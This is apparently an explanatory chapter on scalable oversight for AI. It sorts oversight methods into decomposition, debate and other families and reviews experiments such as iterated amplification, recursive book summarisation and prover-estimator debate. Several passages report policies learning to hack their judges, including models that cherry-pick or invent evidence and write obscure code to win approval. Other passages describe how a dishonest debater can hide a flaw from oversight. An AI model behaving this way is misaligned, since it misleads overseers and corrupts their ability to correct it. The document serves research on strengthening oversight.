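# Scalable Oversight Methods Classified by How They Extend the Overseer

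## What is scalable oversight, and how can its methods be sorted?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot reliably judge unaided. The supervisor, or *overseer*, may be a person or an AI system that people already trust, and may lack time, knowledge or reading speed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term, using the example of a cleaning robot. Ideally, the robot's designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That would take too long to do for every training example, so the designers use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can pass by pushing dirt under a rug.

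The robot's owner could find the dirt by looking longer, but later work focuses more on systems that an overseer could not check even with plenty of time. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) consider systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the problem among its priorities but cautions that the same techniques could help developers push capabilities past what people can monitor. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

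We will use one imaginary case throughout. An AI system has written a 200-page report concluding that a new drug is safe, and a reviewer has one day to decide whether the report is right. An eight-hour day allows less than two and a half minutes per page, too little to rerun an analysis or read the underlying trials. Suppose the safety tables omit patients who dropped out because of side effects, and only a footnote on page 140 reveals this. A competent, honest reviewer could easily miss the footnote and approve the report.

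### From a verdict to a reward

During training, a reviewer's wrong verdict damages more than the report under review, because verdicts shape the system that writes the next one. In reinforcement learning, a model (the *policy*) makes many attempts, each attempt gets a numerical score (the *reward*), and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. In a video game, the environment supplies the score. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) instead derived the reward from the choices of a human overseer, who compares two stretches of behaviour and picks the better one.

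This is the origin of RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three easily confused quantities in it: the correctness developers want, the approval people give under time limits, and a model's prediction of that approval. Approval tracks correctness imperfectly. Most pipelines train the policy on predicted approval because asking people about every attempt costs too much. In RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge gives the verdicts instead. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had their AI judge assess each mathematical solution eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward, so a solution with six favourable votes earned 0.75.

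Every such judge makes mistakes, some of them systematic. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* that training can strengthen an error only if the policy sometimes makes it and the judge then accepts it. Suppose a policy makes 1,000 attempts per training step, 2% of them leave the dropouts out of the safety tables, and the judge accepts half of those. Training then rewards the omission ten times per step. Each reward makes the omission a little more common, which leads to more rewards at the next step. Because an accepted wrong answer earns the same reward as an accepted right one, nothing in the procedure counteracts this growth, which can happen without the policy intending to deceive anyone.

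This gets worse on hard problems, which are the ones people want better oversight for. Lyu and colleagues planted errors in a small model before training it, and the model went on to exploit its judges only on hard problems. Their training method scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. When most attempts fail, an error that the judges accept may be the only success in its group, so training strongly reinforces it. On an easy problem, many correct answers earn the same reward, so training reinforces the error less.

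*Reward hacking* means raising a reward by exploiting its errors instead of doing the task better. When the errors are a judge's, it is called *judge hacking*. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example using small language models and school arithmetic. One policy wrote a fluent solution to a word problem and got every intermediate figure right, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31 instead of 41. The judge, a model several times larger than the policy, accepted the solution.

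Wang's totals follow the same pattern. Over 150 training steps with a weak judge, acceptance of the smallest policy's answers to unseen problems rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. With a stronger judge from the same model family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. This policy did not clearly improve when Wang replaced the judge with the correct answers either, so its flat accuracy under the strong judge proves little. But its accuracy did not collapse in that case, so the weak judge seems to have caused the earlier collapse.

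Human evaluators can be exploited too. Wen and colleagues gave paid evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, the evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although its correctness barely changed. The share of wrong work they approved rose by 24 points on the passages and 18 on the programs. The models had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence, and to write less readable programs that still passed the few simple tests evaluators tend to run. Those models were small by today's standards, but when Kenton and colleagues trained a far more capable policy against a weaker AI judge, reward also rose while accuracy declined.

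Could developers simply collect more judgements? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much improvement a given stock of comparisons can support. They find that the true gain grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far training moves the policy from its starting point. Pushing K beyond what the data support wastes effort or lowers true quality. The logarithm makes extra data a poor bargain: when M is the limit, doubling the gain means quadrupling log M, so a thousand comparisons would have to become a trillion. And this analysis is generous to the judges, because it lets them be noisy but gives them no shared blind spots. If every reviewer misses the footnote on page 140, hiring more reviewers does not help at all. The judgements themselves have to get better, or the training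 has to depend on them less.

### Judging an answer and producing one

Most hopes for better judgements depend on checking work being easier than doing it. The reviewer could not have written the drug report in a day but might still be able to tell whether it is sound. The textbook chapter *Scalable Oversight* (Grey and Segerie, 2024) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to the field.

There is good reason to expect checking an answer to be easier than producing one, because producing it involves a search through possibilities and checking it does not. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to verify. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses a similar asymmetry in memory, where recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone with a reliable checker can also produce answers, by proposing candidates and testing them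 one at a time, so the extra difficulty of producing an answer is the work of searching. Whether a cleverer method can always avoid that search is, roughly, the P versus NP question in computer science.

But sudoku belongs to a class of problems defined by how easy their solutions are to check. Outside that class, the asymmetry can shrink or reverse. Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum, and that fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. He also gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which someone can propose in seconds but which takes years to test for health effects, and drug safety looks like a similar case.

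*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives one reason why checking an answer can be harder than producing one. A producer needs only one correct answer and can choose an obvious one, whereas a checker must judge any answer it is given, including borderline ones. In an extreme case, anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

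An overseer who cannot follow a report can send it back and ask for a clearer one. This works when the report is unintentionally confusing. It helps less when the report looks clear but hides a flaw, as reports tend to do after training against a fallible judge. The overseer then has to search the whole report for a flaw that the author needed to hide in only one place. But once somebody points to a footnote on page 140, checking the complaint may take ten minutes. Several oversight methods depend on this difference between finding a flaw and confirming one.

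The experimental evidence mostly suggests that checking is easier than solving. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had human experts mark 1,860 steps in leading models' solutions to olympiad-level problems, then had 29 models mark the same steps. With a few exceptions, the models checked solutions correctly more often than they solved the problems. This comparison slightly favours checking, because a model can get a yes-or-no verdict right by luck but not an olympiad proof. The weaker checkers also marked nearly every step as correct, which is a particularly bad failure for oversight because it lets errors through.

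### Five ways to extend the overseer

Suppose the reviewer cannot judge the drug's safety in a day without help. Decomposition would split the question into smaller ones that each take minutes to settle, such as whether the tables count the patients who dropped out, and build the verdict from the answers. Adversarial argument would have a second AI argue that the drug is dangerous, and would reward each AI for persuading the reviewer. AI assistance would give the reviewer a helper that flags doubtful passages in the report and explains what may be wrong with them. Checkability constraints would require the report's author to write something a reviewer can follow and verify in a day. Generalization would train a model on reports whose verdicts are well established, such as those on drugs used for decades, in the hope that it judges the new report correctly, and would leave the reviewer's own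 abilities unchanged.

| Family | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | The size of the judgement | People can judge the pieces, and correct pieces add up to a correct whole |
| Adversarial argument | The evidence the judge hears | Before this judge, a true case is easier to defend than a false one |
| AI assistance | The evaluator's abilities | The help exposes more errors than it introduces or conceals |
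| Checkability constraints | The form of the work | The AI can do the valuable work in a form the overseer can verify |
| Generalization | What a model infers from trusted labels | The model extends what the labels get right to cases the overseer cannot judge |

Generalization differs somewhat from the other methods. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish improving human supervision from getting a model to perform well beyond the supervision it received. A method of the second kind can succeed even if the reviewer never gets better at reading drug reports.

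Real proposals combine elements of several families, so each is placed in the family whose assumption, if false, would make it fail. For example, suppose an AI writes objections to the drug report. If it is rewarded for beating the report's author before the reviewer, the scheme depends on truth having an advantage in argument. If a false case is just as easy to defend, the reviewer will hear two persuasive cases and learn little, so the scheme counts as adversarial argument. If developers instead train the same AI to help the reviewer notice mistakes, with no contest to win, the scheme can work even if lies are easy to defend. It fails if the objections distract the reviewer or miss the same flaws the reviewer would miss, so it counts as AI assistance, even though the AI might write identical objections under both schemes.

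Sorting methods by point of failure groups them differently from the usual labels, which mostly follow technique. Grey and Segerie, for instance, give task decomposition and iterated amplification separate headings. Sorting by point of failure lets a reader see which experiment would count against a proposal. If a proposal needs two assumptions to hold, it combines two families and has the weak points of both.

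### Testing oversight before anyone has to rely on it

If nobody knows whether the drug report is right, researchers can't tell whether a new oversight method led the reviewer to the right verdict. They therefore set up situations in which they know the correct answer, called the *ground truth*, and hide it from the judge.

The cheapest way to test an oversight method is to let a weaker AI stand in for the human. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with the smaller Flash Lite as its judge, which could solve only about two-thirds of the mathematics problems. They left the judge unchanged and used the correct answers only to measure the results. Burns and colleagues had a model of roughly GPT-2's ability label examples for the much stronger GPT-4. Such experiments run quickly and need no human participants, but Burns and colleagues acknowledge that small models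 may err differently from people. A strong model may also find human mistakes easier to imitate than a small model's, which would make the experiments look more promising than oversight by real people.

Another approach is to hide the source from the judge. In the standard version, which Julian Michael describes in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, AIs or people argue over a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that they have read and the judge has not. Debaters may show the judge verified quotations. With two possible answers, a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, equally likely to be right or wrong, and nobody replies. Hiding the story limits what the judge knows but not the judge's skill, whereas the drug reviewer has the opposite problem, with all 200 pages available. Bowman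 and colleagues come closer to the reviewer's position by giving participants five minutes for stories that normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

*Sandwiching*, which Bowman and colleagues developed from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra, places a model between non-experts, who know less than the model about the task, and experts, who know enough to grade it. Cotra's example is whether people with no clinical training can get a language model to give only sound medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. The non-experts work on the model using the oversight method under test, and the experts look at the result only after the non-experts are satisfied. If the result is bad, the researchers revise the method and the non-experts start again.

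The repetition is meant to produce a method that works on the first attempt, because no expert will be able to check the results of a system beyond everyone's competence. (Bowman and colleagues tested the design with a chat assistant, and their results belong under AI assistance.) Michael argues that if a method lifts non-experts to expert level, that is evidence it could lift experts above their own level. This evidence is limited because the method is scored against the experts' verdict, so a mistake that also fools the experts won't show up in the score.

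To compare results, researchers often report the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

The baseline is performance without the method, and the ceiling is performance with ideal supervision, usually training on the correct answers. If a model reaches 60% accuracy under ordinary supervision, 75% with the new method and 90% with ideal supervision, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15 / 30 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the method made no difference, 1 means it matched ideal supervision, and a negative score means it lowered performance.

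PGR doesn't show how large the gap is. Kenton and colleagues report that adding an opposing AI raised their policy's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, against a ceiling of 77.3%. That gain of 2.1 points out of a possible 4.7 gives a PGR of about 0.45, nearly the same as the 15-point gain in the invented example. Baselines also differ between papers. Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's own accuracy, while Kenton and colleagues use the accuracy of a policy trained against the same judge without an opponent. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about which method is better by comparing a PGR of 0.5 in one paper with 0.45 in another.

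## Can a hard judgement be split into parts a person can check?

Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones, which people or models answer, and builds the verdict from the answers. If a smaller question is still too hard, someone splits it again. This produces a tree, with the original question at the root and questions small enough to answer directly at the leaves. *Factored cognition* is the broader idea that people or models can do complex thinking this way, each seeing only a small piece.

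Some ways of splitting the drug report would miss the flaw. If 200 people each check one page, the safety tables look fine on their own, the footnote on page 140 looks ordinary, and nobody raises an alarm. Splitting by question works better. One person looks up how many patients entered the trials and finds 4,000. Another counts the patients in the safety tables and finds 3,700. A third, who sees only those two numbers, can ask what happened to the other 300, and a fourth can search the report for the explanation. None of them needs to understand the whole report, but someone has to think of comparing the two numbers.

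### Training a model to imitate a team

A full tree for one report might contain hundreds of questions, too many to hire a person for each. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification*, which uses copies of a model instead. A person sends subquestions to the copies and uses their answers to decide on an overall answer. Training then adjusts the model to predict the team's answer without going through the subquestions. The person works with copies of the improved model in the next round, and the process repeats. Grey and Segerie call the teamwork *amplification* and the training *distillation*.

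At the start the model answers at random, so the reviewer can settle only easy questions, such as how many patients a table covers. The model learns to answer those. In the next round the reviewer can ask it for several such counts and work out whether the tables account for every patient, and the model learns to answer that question directly. In later rounds it might learn to judge whether the safety data are complete, and eventually whether the drug is safe.

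The imagined team grows quickly. If the reviewer asks ten subquestions each time, a second-round answer draws on the work of 11 reviewers (one person plus ten imitations), a third-round answer on 111 and a fourth-round answer on 1,111. No one has to grade a 200-page report as a whole. The standard for a good answer, including value judgements such as how much risk is acceptable, comes entirely from how the reviewer splits questions and weighs the replies.

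### How errors add up

This approach assumes that every hard judgement can be split into small ones, and that errors in the small ones do not accumulate when the answers are combined. The second assumption is easier to quantify.

Suppose the drug report needs 100 checks, each of which goes wrong 1% of the time, and suppose the errors are independent. The chance that at least one check goes wrong is

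1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63%. To bring that down to 5%, each check would have to go wrong only about once in 2,000 times.

The harm one error does depends on how the answers combine. In a calculation where each step uses the previous result, one mistake usually makes all the later results wrong. The research group EleutherAI saw this when it gave nested arithmetic problems to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Working step by step, the model got 66% right with one level of nesting, 39% with two and 17% with three. This was still better than answering directly, which scored 15%, 4% and 2%.

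A safety review can better tolerate mistakes in individual checks. Suppose the reviewer rejects the report if any of the 100 checks finds a flaw. A sound report then has a 63% chance of setting off a false alarm, but a report with one real flaw gets through only if the check that covers the flaw goes wrong, which happens at most 1% of the time. False alarms also take little work to resolve. If a second person rechecks every alarm, the chance of wrongly rejecting a sound report falls to about 1%, and this adds only one check per report on average. The chance of missing the real flaw rises to about 2%, because now either person can miss it.

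When every answer has to be right, three people can answer each question and take the majority answer. This reduces the error rate per question from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chance of any error among 100 questions to 3%, but it takes three times the work.

These repairs depend heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose half of each person's errors are shared by everyone, because some passages mislead any reader. Majority voting among three people then leaves a 40% chance of at least one error in 100 questions, and adding more people cannot bring it below 39%. Iterated amplification is especially vulnerable because its team consists of copies of one model, which will tend to make the same mistakes.

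Checking answers against each other can catch errors that voting cannot. One task in Christiano and colleagues' experiments was to find the shortest route between two points in a network. The procedure asks the model for the first stop on the route, then tests whether that stop is next to the starting point. If it isn't, the procedure returns a question mark instead of passing the bad answer upwards. The comparison of 4,000 patients with 3,700 works the same way.

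### Does imitation lose something in every round?

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five algorithmic tasks, including finding routes in networks of up to 64 points and tracking where an item ends up when the same shuffle is repeated. A hand-written program stood in for the person. The loop learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers, but needed about twice the computation per question. Ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers, whereas the loop used between 6,000 and 24,000 examples from the program of how to split a problem, depending on the task.

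The experiments also confirmed a worry about imitation, since the model was always less accurate than the team it copied, and the next team up had to rely on several of its answers at once. The shuffling task allows a rough calculation of how these errors could accumulate. To apply a shuffle 32 times, the team asks the model to apply it 16 times and then 16 more. For each of those answers, the model imitates a team that asked it to apply the shuffle 8 times and then 8 more, and so on. Five levels of imitation involve 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 answers, all of which have to be right. If each imitation fails independently 1% of the time, the final answer is right 73% of the time. With a failure rate of 0.1%, it is right 97% of the time with five levels, but only 36% of the time with ten.

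In practice the losses were small enough for the method to work. Training moved to larger problems only once the model predicted the team's answers with at least 85% accuracy, and it continued on the smaller ones, so the model's answers to those could improve before much depended on them. This is a reasonable reply to the objection for tasks like these. It is weaker for drug reports, because developers could measure how closely the model matches the team but not whether the team was right.

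The five tasks were also about as well suited to decomposition as tasks can be. The program could always split the problem, and the simplest questions, such as where one shuffle sends one item, always received correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say the results do not show whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Summarising books a passage at a time

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split up a messier task, summarising whole books. Their labellers needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, which is too slow to give a model much feedback. So the team at OpenAI cut each book into about 200 pieces on average. A version of GPT-3 summarised each piece, then summarised the summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labellers trained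 the model by writing summaries and comparing pairs of them for single steps in this process, reading only the text that went into that step. Each task took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

For the final test, labellers read 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had never seen, and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes received these scores too. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than human-written ones, and they often read like lists of events.

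Errors did build up. Whole-book summaries scored clearly lower than summaries at any single level of the tree. Labellers also agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so feedback became less reliable towards the top. Training on the whole tree worked no better than training on only the first 10 to 13 pieces of each book and their joint summary. The last large model trained on the whole tree was worse than the one before it, and the team could not work out why.

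Part of the trouble was that labellers checked each summary against the summaries below it, not the book. If a lower summary contained an invented event, a higher summary that repeated it faithfully would get a good rating. Wu and colleagues suggest letting labellers and models go back to the original text when something looks wrong. They didn't do this because it would have made the labellers' work harder and their models could read only a short stretch of text at a time. Later models can read far more at once, which makes this correction much more practical than it was in 2021.

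Other mistakes came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The model reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter shows that the request was for a dance. A careful person who saw only that passage could have made the same mistake, so having three people read it and vote would not have helped much.

### When people see only one step

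Ought (2020), a research organisation that studied factored cognition, tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could together tell if its conclusion was true. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations against each step. At least four judges, who did not see the review, estimated how likely each step was to hold. Ought counted the main claim as true only if every step passed.

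The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than guessing. With the full arguments, which had about four steps each, the procedure accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true. It rejected the other 14 true claims, and its accuracy was 69%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the cut-offs for a pass after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59% or 55% with other plausible cut-offs. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. A simpler version, with quotations but no intermediate claims, reached 65%, so there is little sign that the extra level of splitting helped.

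Under one of the middling cut-offs, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had failed to notice that a necessary piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The supporting claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic treatment of history. The expert arguing against the claim could respond only with quotations, and a quotation can't show that something is missing. The drug report has the same type of flaw, because its safety tables leave some people out.

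Asking people to solve a problem in pieces went worse than asking them to check one. In an earlier experiment by Ought, people took turns on programming puzzles, each working for a few minutes and leaving notes in a shared document for the next person. Participants said they spent much of each turn working out what the others had done, and in some cases one person ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle. Handovers worked better when someone defined a step that made sense without the rest of the problem. That wasn't always possible, because finding a bug, for instance, often requires understanding both the puzzle and the code.

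### Expertise that resists splitting

The relay experiment points to a more general objection, that some judgements are hard to split into parts. An experienced toxicologist might sense that a pattern of side effects is wrong before being able to say why, and someone who cannot explain a judgement cannot easily turn it into a list of subquestions. Engineers make a related complaint that the best fix for a hardware fault is sometimes a change to the software, which only a person who understands both is likely to think of. Even one important judgement that cannot be split is a problem for oversight that depends on splitting every judgement.

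Christiano and colleagues reply that the split does not have to be efficient. If a person with ten copies of a model does even slightly better than one copy alone, the model can still improve by learning from the team's answers. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to be one that people could do in parallel. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite career interests and office politics, which the copies don't have. The trained model also does not have to split the problem the way the team did. It learns to match the team's answers and may find its own way of treating the problem as a whole.

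This answers the complaint about inefficiency better than the one about intuition. A small gain per round is enough only if the gains continue, and they could stop well below the level of a good toxicologist. Still, the complaint about intuition is often overstated, because an expert at a leaf of the tree doesn't have to explain anything. A cardiologist can look at one heart trace and call it abnormal, and the rest of the tree can use that answer. Tacit expertise is a problem for decomposition mainly when the expert needs to see more of the case than fits into one small question.

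*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses this kind of narrow, unexplained judgement for multiple-choice questions that no single expert can answer, such as diagnoses that could fall in any of several specialities. For each question, the method picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the answer lies in that person's field. A cardiologist who says no rules out one option without knowing the right one.

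Enough of these partial answers reveal how accurate an AI system is. Suppose there are K options, and the system picks the option that the specialist has ruled out on a share h of the questions. Each wrong option is equally likely to be the one ruled out, so a wrong answer lands on it with probability 1/(K − 1). That gives

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × h

If a system picks the ruled-out option 10% of the time on questions with four options, it is right 70% of the time. Ruling out one option gives less information than identifying the correct answer, so the method needs more labels for the same precision. It needs 3.5 times as many with four options and a system that is right 80% of the time, and 71 times as many with 16 options and a system that is right 20% of the time.

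Yin and colleagues tried this on standard question sets using small OpenAI models. With enough labels to make up for the lost precision, the estimates came within about four percentage points of the accuracy measured with all the correct answers. The method worked much less well for sorting Japanese financial reports into 16 industries. On the smaller version of that dataset, it estimated the system's accuracy at 11%, with a typical error of 16 points either way. They also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways to organise AI agents, and the resulting designs beat hand-made ones on all three question sets they tried.

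Yin and colleagues used no real specialists. They generated the labels from known answers, so their simulated experts never made mistakes and the experts' fields never overlapped. Real mistakes could matter a lot, because the formula multiplies any error in h by K − 1. With 16 options, an error of one point becomes 15 points. They distinguish their method from task decomposition because it divides the expertise and leaves the question whole, but both approaches assume that people can judge the parts and that the parts can be combined. Here the combined result is an average over many questions. A regulator could use the method to learn how often an AI system is right about drug safety, but not whether a particular report is wrong.

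### Harm spread over innocent-looking parts

Even if every small judgement is correct, the whole can still be wrong. Suppose the drug report involves 20 choices about how to count and classify side effects. Each choice is defensible, and each lowers the reported rate of a serious side effect by 3%. Together they reduce it to just over half the true rate (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Twenty reviewers who each examine one choice can all correctly approve it as within normal practice.

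Wu and colleagues describe an innocent version of this problem in novels. Love or resentment may build up through small details in many chapters, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The model that writes the final summary then receives none of these details, even if the feeling is a main theme of the book.

One remedy is to have the reviewers at the leaves of the tree report more than a pass or a fail. If each of the 20 reviewers records which way a choice pushes the result and roughly how much, whoever combines the answers can see that all 20 choices push it the same way. This catches the small biases in the count of side effects because somebody thought to add them up. A bias that no question in the tree covers would still go unnoticed, and a model trained against the reviewers' verdicts will tend to drift towards whatever the questions leave out. Debate tries to address this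 by rewarding a second AI for finding the branch where the argument fails.

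## Why might truth win when two AIs argue?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AIs on a debate game. Two AIs see the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning each debater loses whatever the other gains, so a debater that lets a false statement pass gives up some of its own reward.

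Suppose one AI defends the drug report and another attacks it. The critic says that the safety tables leave out 300 patients. The defender replies that these patients dropped out for reasons unrelated to the drug. The critic then quotes the footnote on page 140, which gives side effects as the reason. The reviewer now only has to read the footnote. If the critic had invented the quotation, the defender could have asked the reviewer to check page 140.

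A judge can feel sure too early, so the debate should continue until neither AI has anything left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. Bali sounds better until the first AI points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second AI then replies that an express passport takes only two weeks, and Bali sounds better again. If the first AI switches from Alaska to Hawaii partway through, it loses, because it has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer.

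Debate is mainly a training method. If an AI learns from debating that true answers win, developers can later ask it a question and use its opening answer without running a debate.

### Following one branch

In decomposition, people or models answer every question in the tree. Debaters instead choose a single path from the root to one leaf, so a debate is short even when the full argument is enormous.

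Suppose the report's conclusion depends on a simulation of how the drug builds up in the body. The simulation has 2²⁰ (1,048,576) steps, and each step is a simple calculation from the result of the one before. The author states the final drug level, and the critic disputes it. The author must then state the level at the halfway point. If the final level is wrong, at least one half of the simulation contains a mistake, and the critic names the half it disputes. The author states the level in the middle of that half, the critic chooses again, and so on. After 20 halvings, one step remains, and the judge does that calculation.

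An honest author will pass this test because every figure it gives is true, so the last step will check out whichever part the critic chooses to examine. A lying author must have made a false step somewhere, and a critic that knows the correct figures can narrow the search to that step. A simulation a thousand times longer would need only ten more rounds. The method requires the simulation to be deterministic, as Irving and colleagues point out. If the steps involved chance, there would be no single correct figure for the halfway point.

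The judge does very little in this game, but to know which half contains the mistake, the critic has to run the simulation itself or find some shortcut.

### How far could a perfect debate reach?

Irving and colleagues use computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them, to show how far this might extend. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. For an input of size n = 1,000, an algorithm that takes n² steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰¹. Theorists usually treat polynomial time as a stand-in for "feasible", and here it describes what the judge can do.

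A judge working alone can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI may propose a solution for the judge to check, as with a completed sudoku, the class grows to NP. With an opponent, the author needs a case that survives every possible rebuttal. Over many rounds, the author wins if

there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … the judge accepts

where the x's are the author's statements and the y's are the critic's. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debates of this form can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly. Researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

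The halving game illustrates why this works. A computer with 1,000 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so it can run for about that many steps before it repeats itself. No judge could follow such a computation, but halving it down to one step takes only 1,000 rounds, and each statement describes just 1,000 bits of memory.

The theorem assumes *optimal play*, where both debaters always make the best possible statement, however much computation that takes. A critic choosing between two halves of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would have to know the results of a calculation that no physical computer could finish. The judge also has to apply the rules without mistakes, and training has to reach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on alone. Irving and colleagues mention that training might not settle there because the AIs could learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies,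 and then lose to the next lie. They present the complexity results as analogies and don't expect real AIs to solve everything in PSPACE.

In practice, debate depends on the weaker claim that a lie is harder to defend than to expose in front of the particular judge being used. Whether this is true could vary with the judge and the subject. It might hold for arithmetic but not for toxicology, for example. Debate also needs some evidence that neither debater can fake, such as verified quotations. Argument alone can't show whether a coin that nobody is allowed to see came up heads.

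### Knowing there is a flaw without finding it

To expose a lie, an honest debater usually has to point to it, which is sometimes impossible. In the *obfuscated arguments problem*, a dishonest debater splits a claim into parts so that at least one part must be false, but neither debater can work out which. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it had come up unprompted in debate experiments.

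*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers as an example. Take a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but it does not reveal the factors. A common form of encryption relies on how hard they are to find. Suppose a dishonest AI claims the number is prime. It splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that no range contains a factor.

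The critic can tell that this is false, but to win it has to guess which half of the range contains a factor, then which half of that half, and so on about 2,000 times. The debate almost certainly ends at a number that is not a factor, the judge confirms this, and the author wins with a false claim.

Under looser rules, the critic could win this case by showing the judge the Miller–Rabin test. The worry is about disputes where the critic's reasons are too complicated for the judge to follow. Suppose the author in the drug example supports its conclusion with 1,000 claims, each about a different hospital. The critic has good statistical grounds to think one of them is false, but checking each one would take weeks. If the critic picks a claim at random, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

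The judge also can't simply accept a critic's complaint that "there is a mistake here somewhere, but I can't find it". A dishonest critic could say the same about a sound report, and the judge couldn't tell which complaint was honest.

### Making the author write everything down

One response is to give up the shortcut, as in *doubly-efficient debate*, which Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2023. One debater has to write out the complete argument, down to steps a person could judge. An honest critic can go through the steps in order until it reaches a bad one, and the judge looks only at the disputed step. An honest debater with limited computing power can therefore always win, which the PSPACE theorem doesn't guarantee.

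This blocks the trick with the 617-digit number, because the author would have to write out a separate check for every possible factor, far more than any computer could produce.

The guarantee covers only questions that have a complete argument short enough to write out, with steps that a person can judge correctly. That rules out many of the cases that made debate attractive. In the later paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this requirement to asking a programmer to document how and why every piece of a large program works, so thoroughly that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. For the drug report, the author would have to write an appendix much longer than the report itself, and the critic would have to check it, though the reviewer wouldn't have to read it.

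### Asking the critic for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate* keeps the shortcut but changes the critic's task. One AI, the *prover*, gives an answer and splits it into a few smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, says how likely each claim is to be true, and may also say how the claims depend on each other. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether the probability is too high or too low, and splits that claim further. Human judgement settles the last claim, at the bottom of the tree.

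At each level, the prover's reward depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities fit its earlier one. Suppose the estimator gave a claim a 90% chance, but its probabilities for the parts imply 40%. The prover gains if it said the 90% was too high and loses if it said it was too low. The gain or loss grows with the discrepancy.

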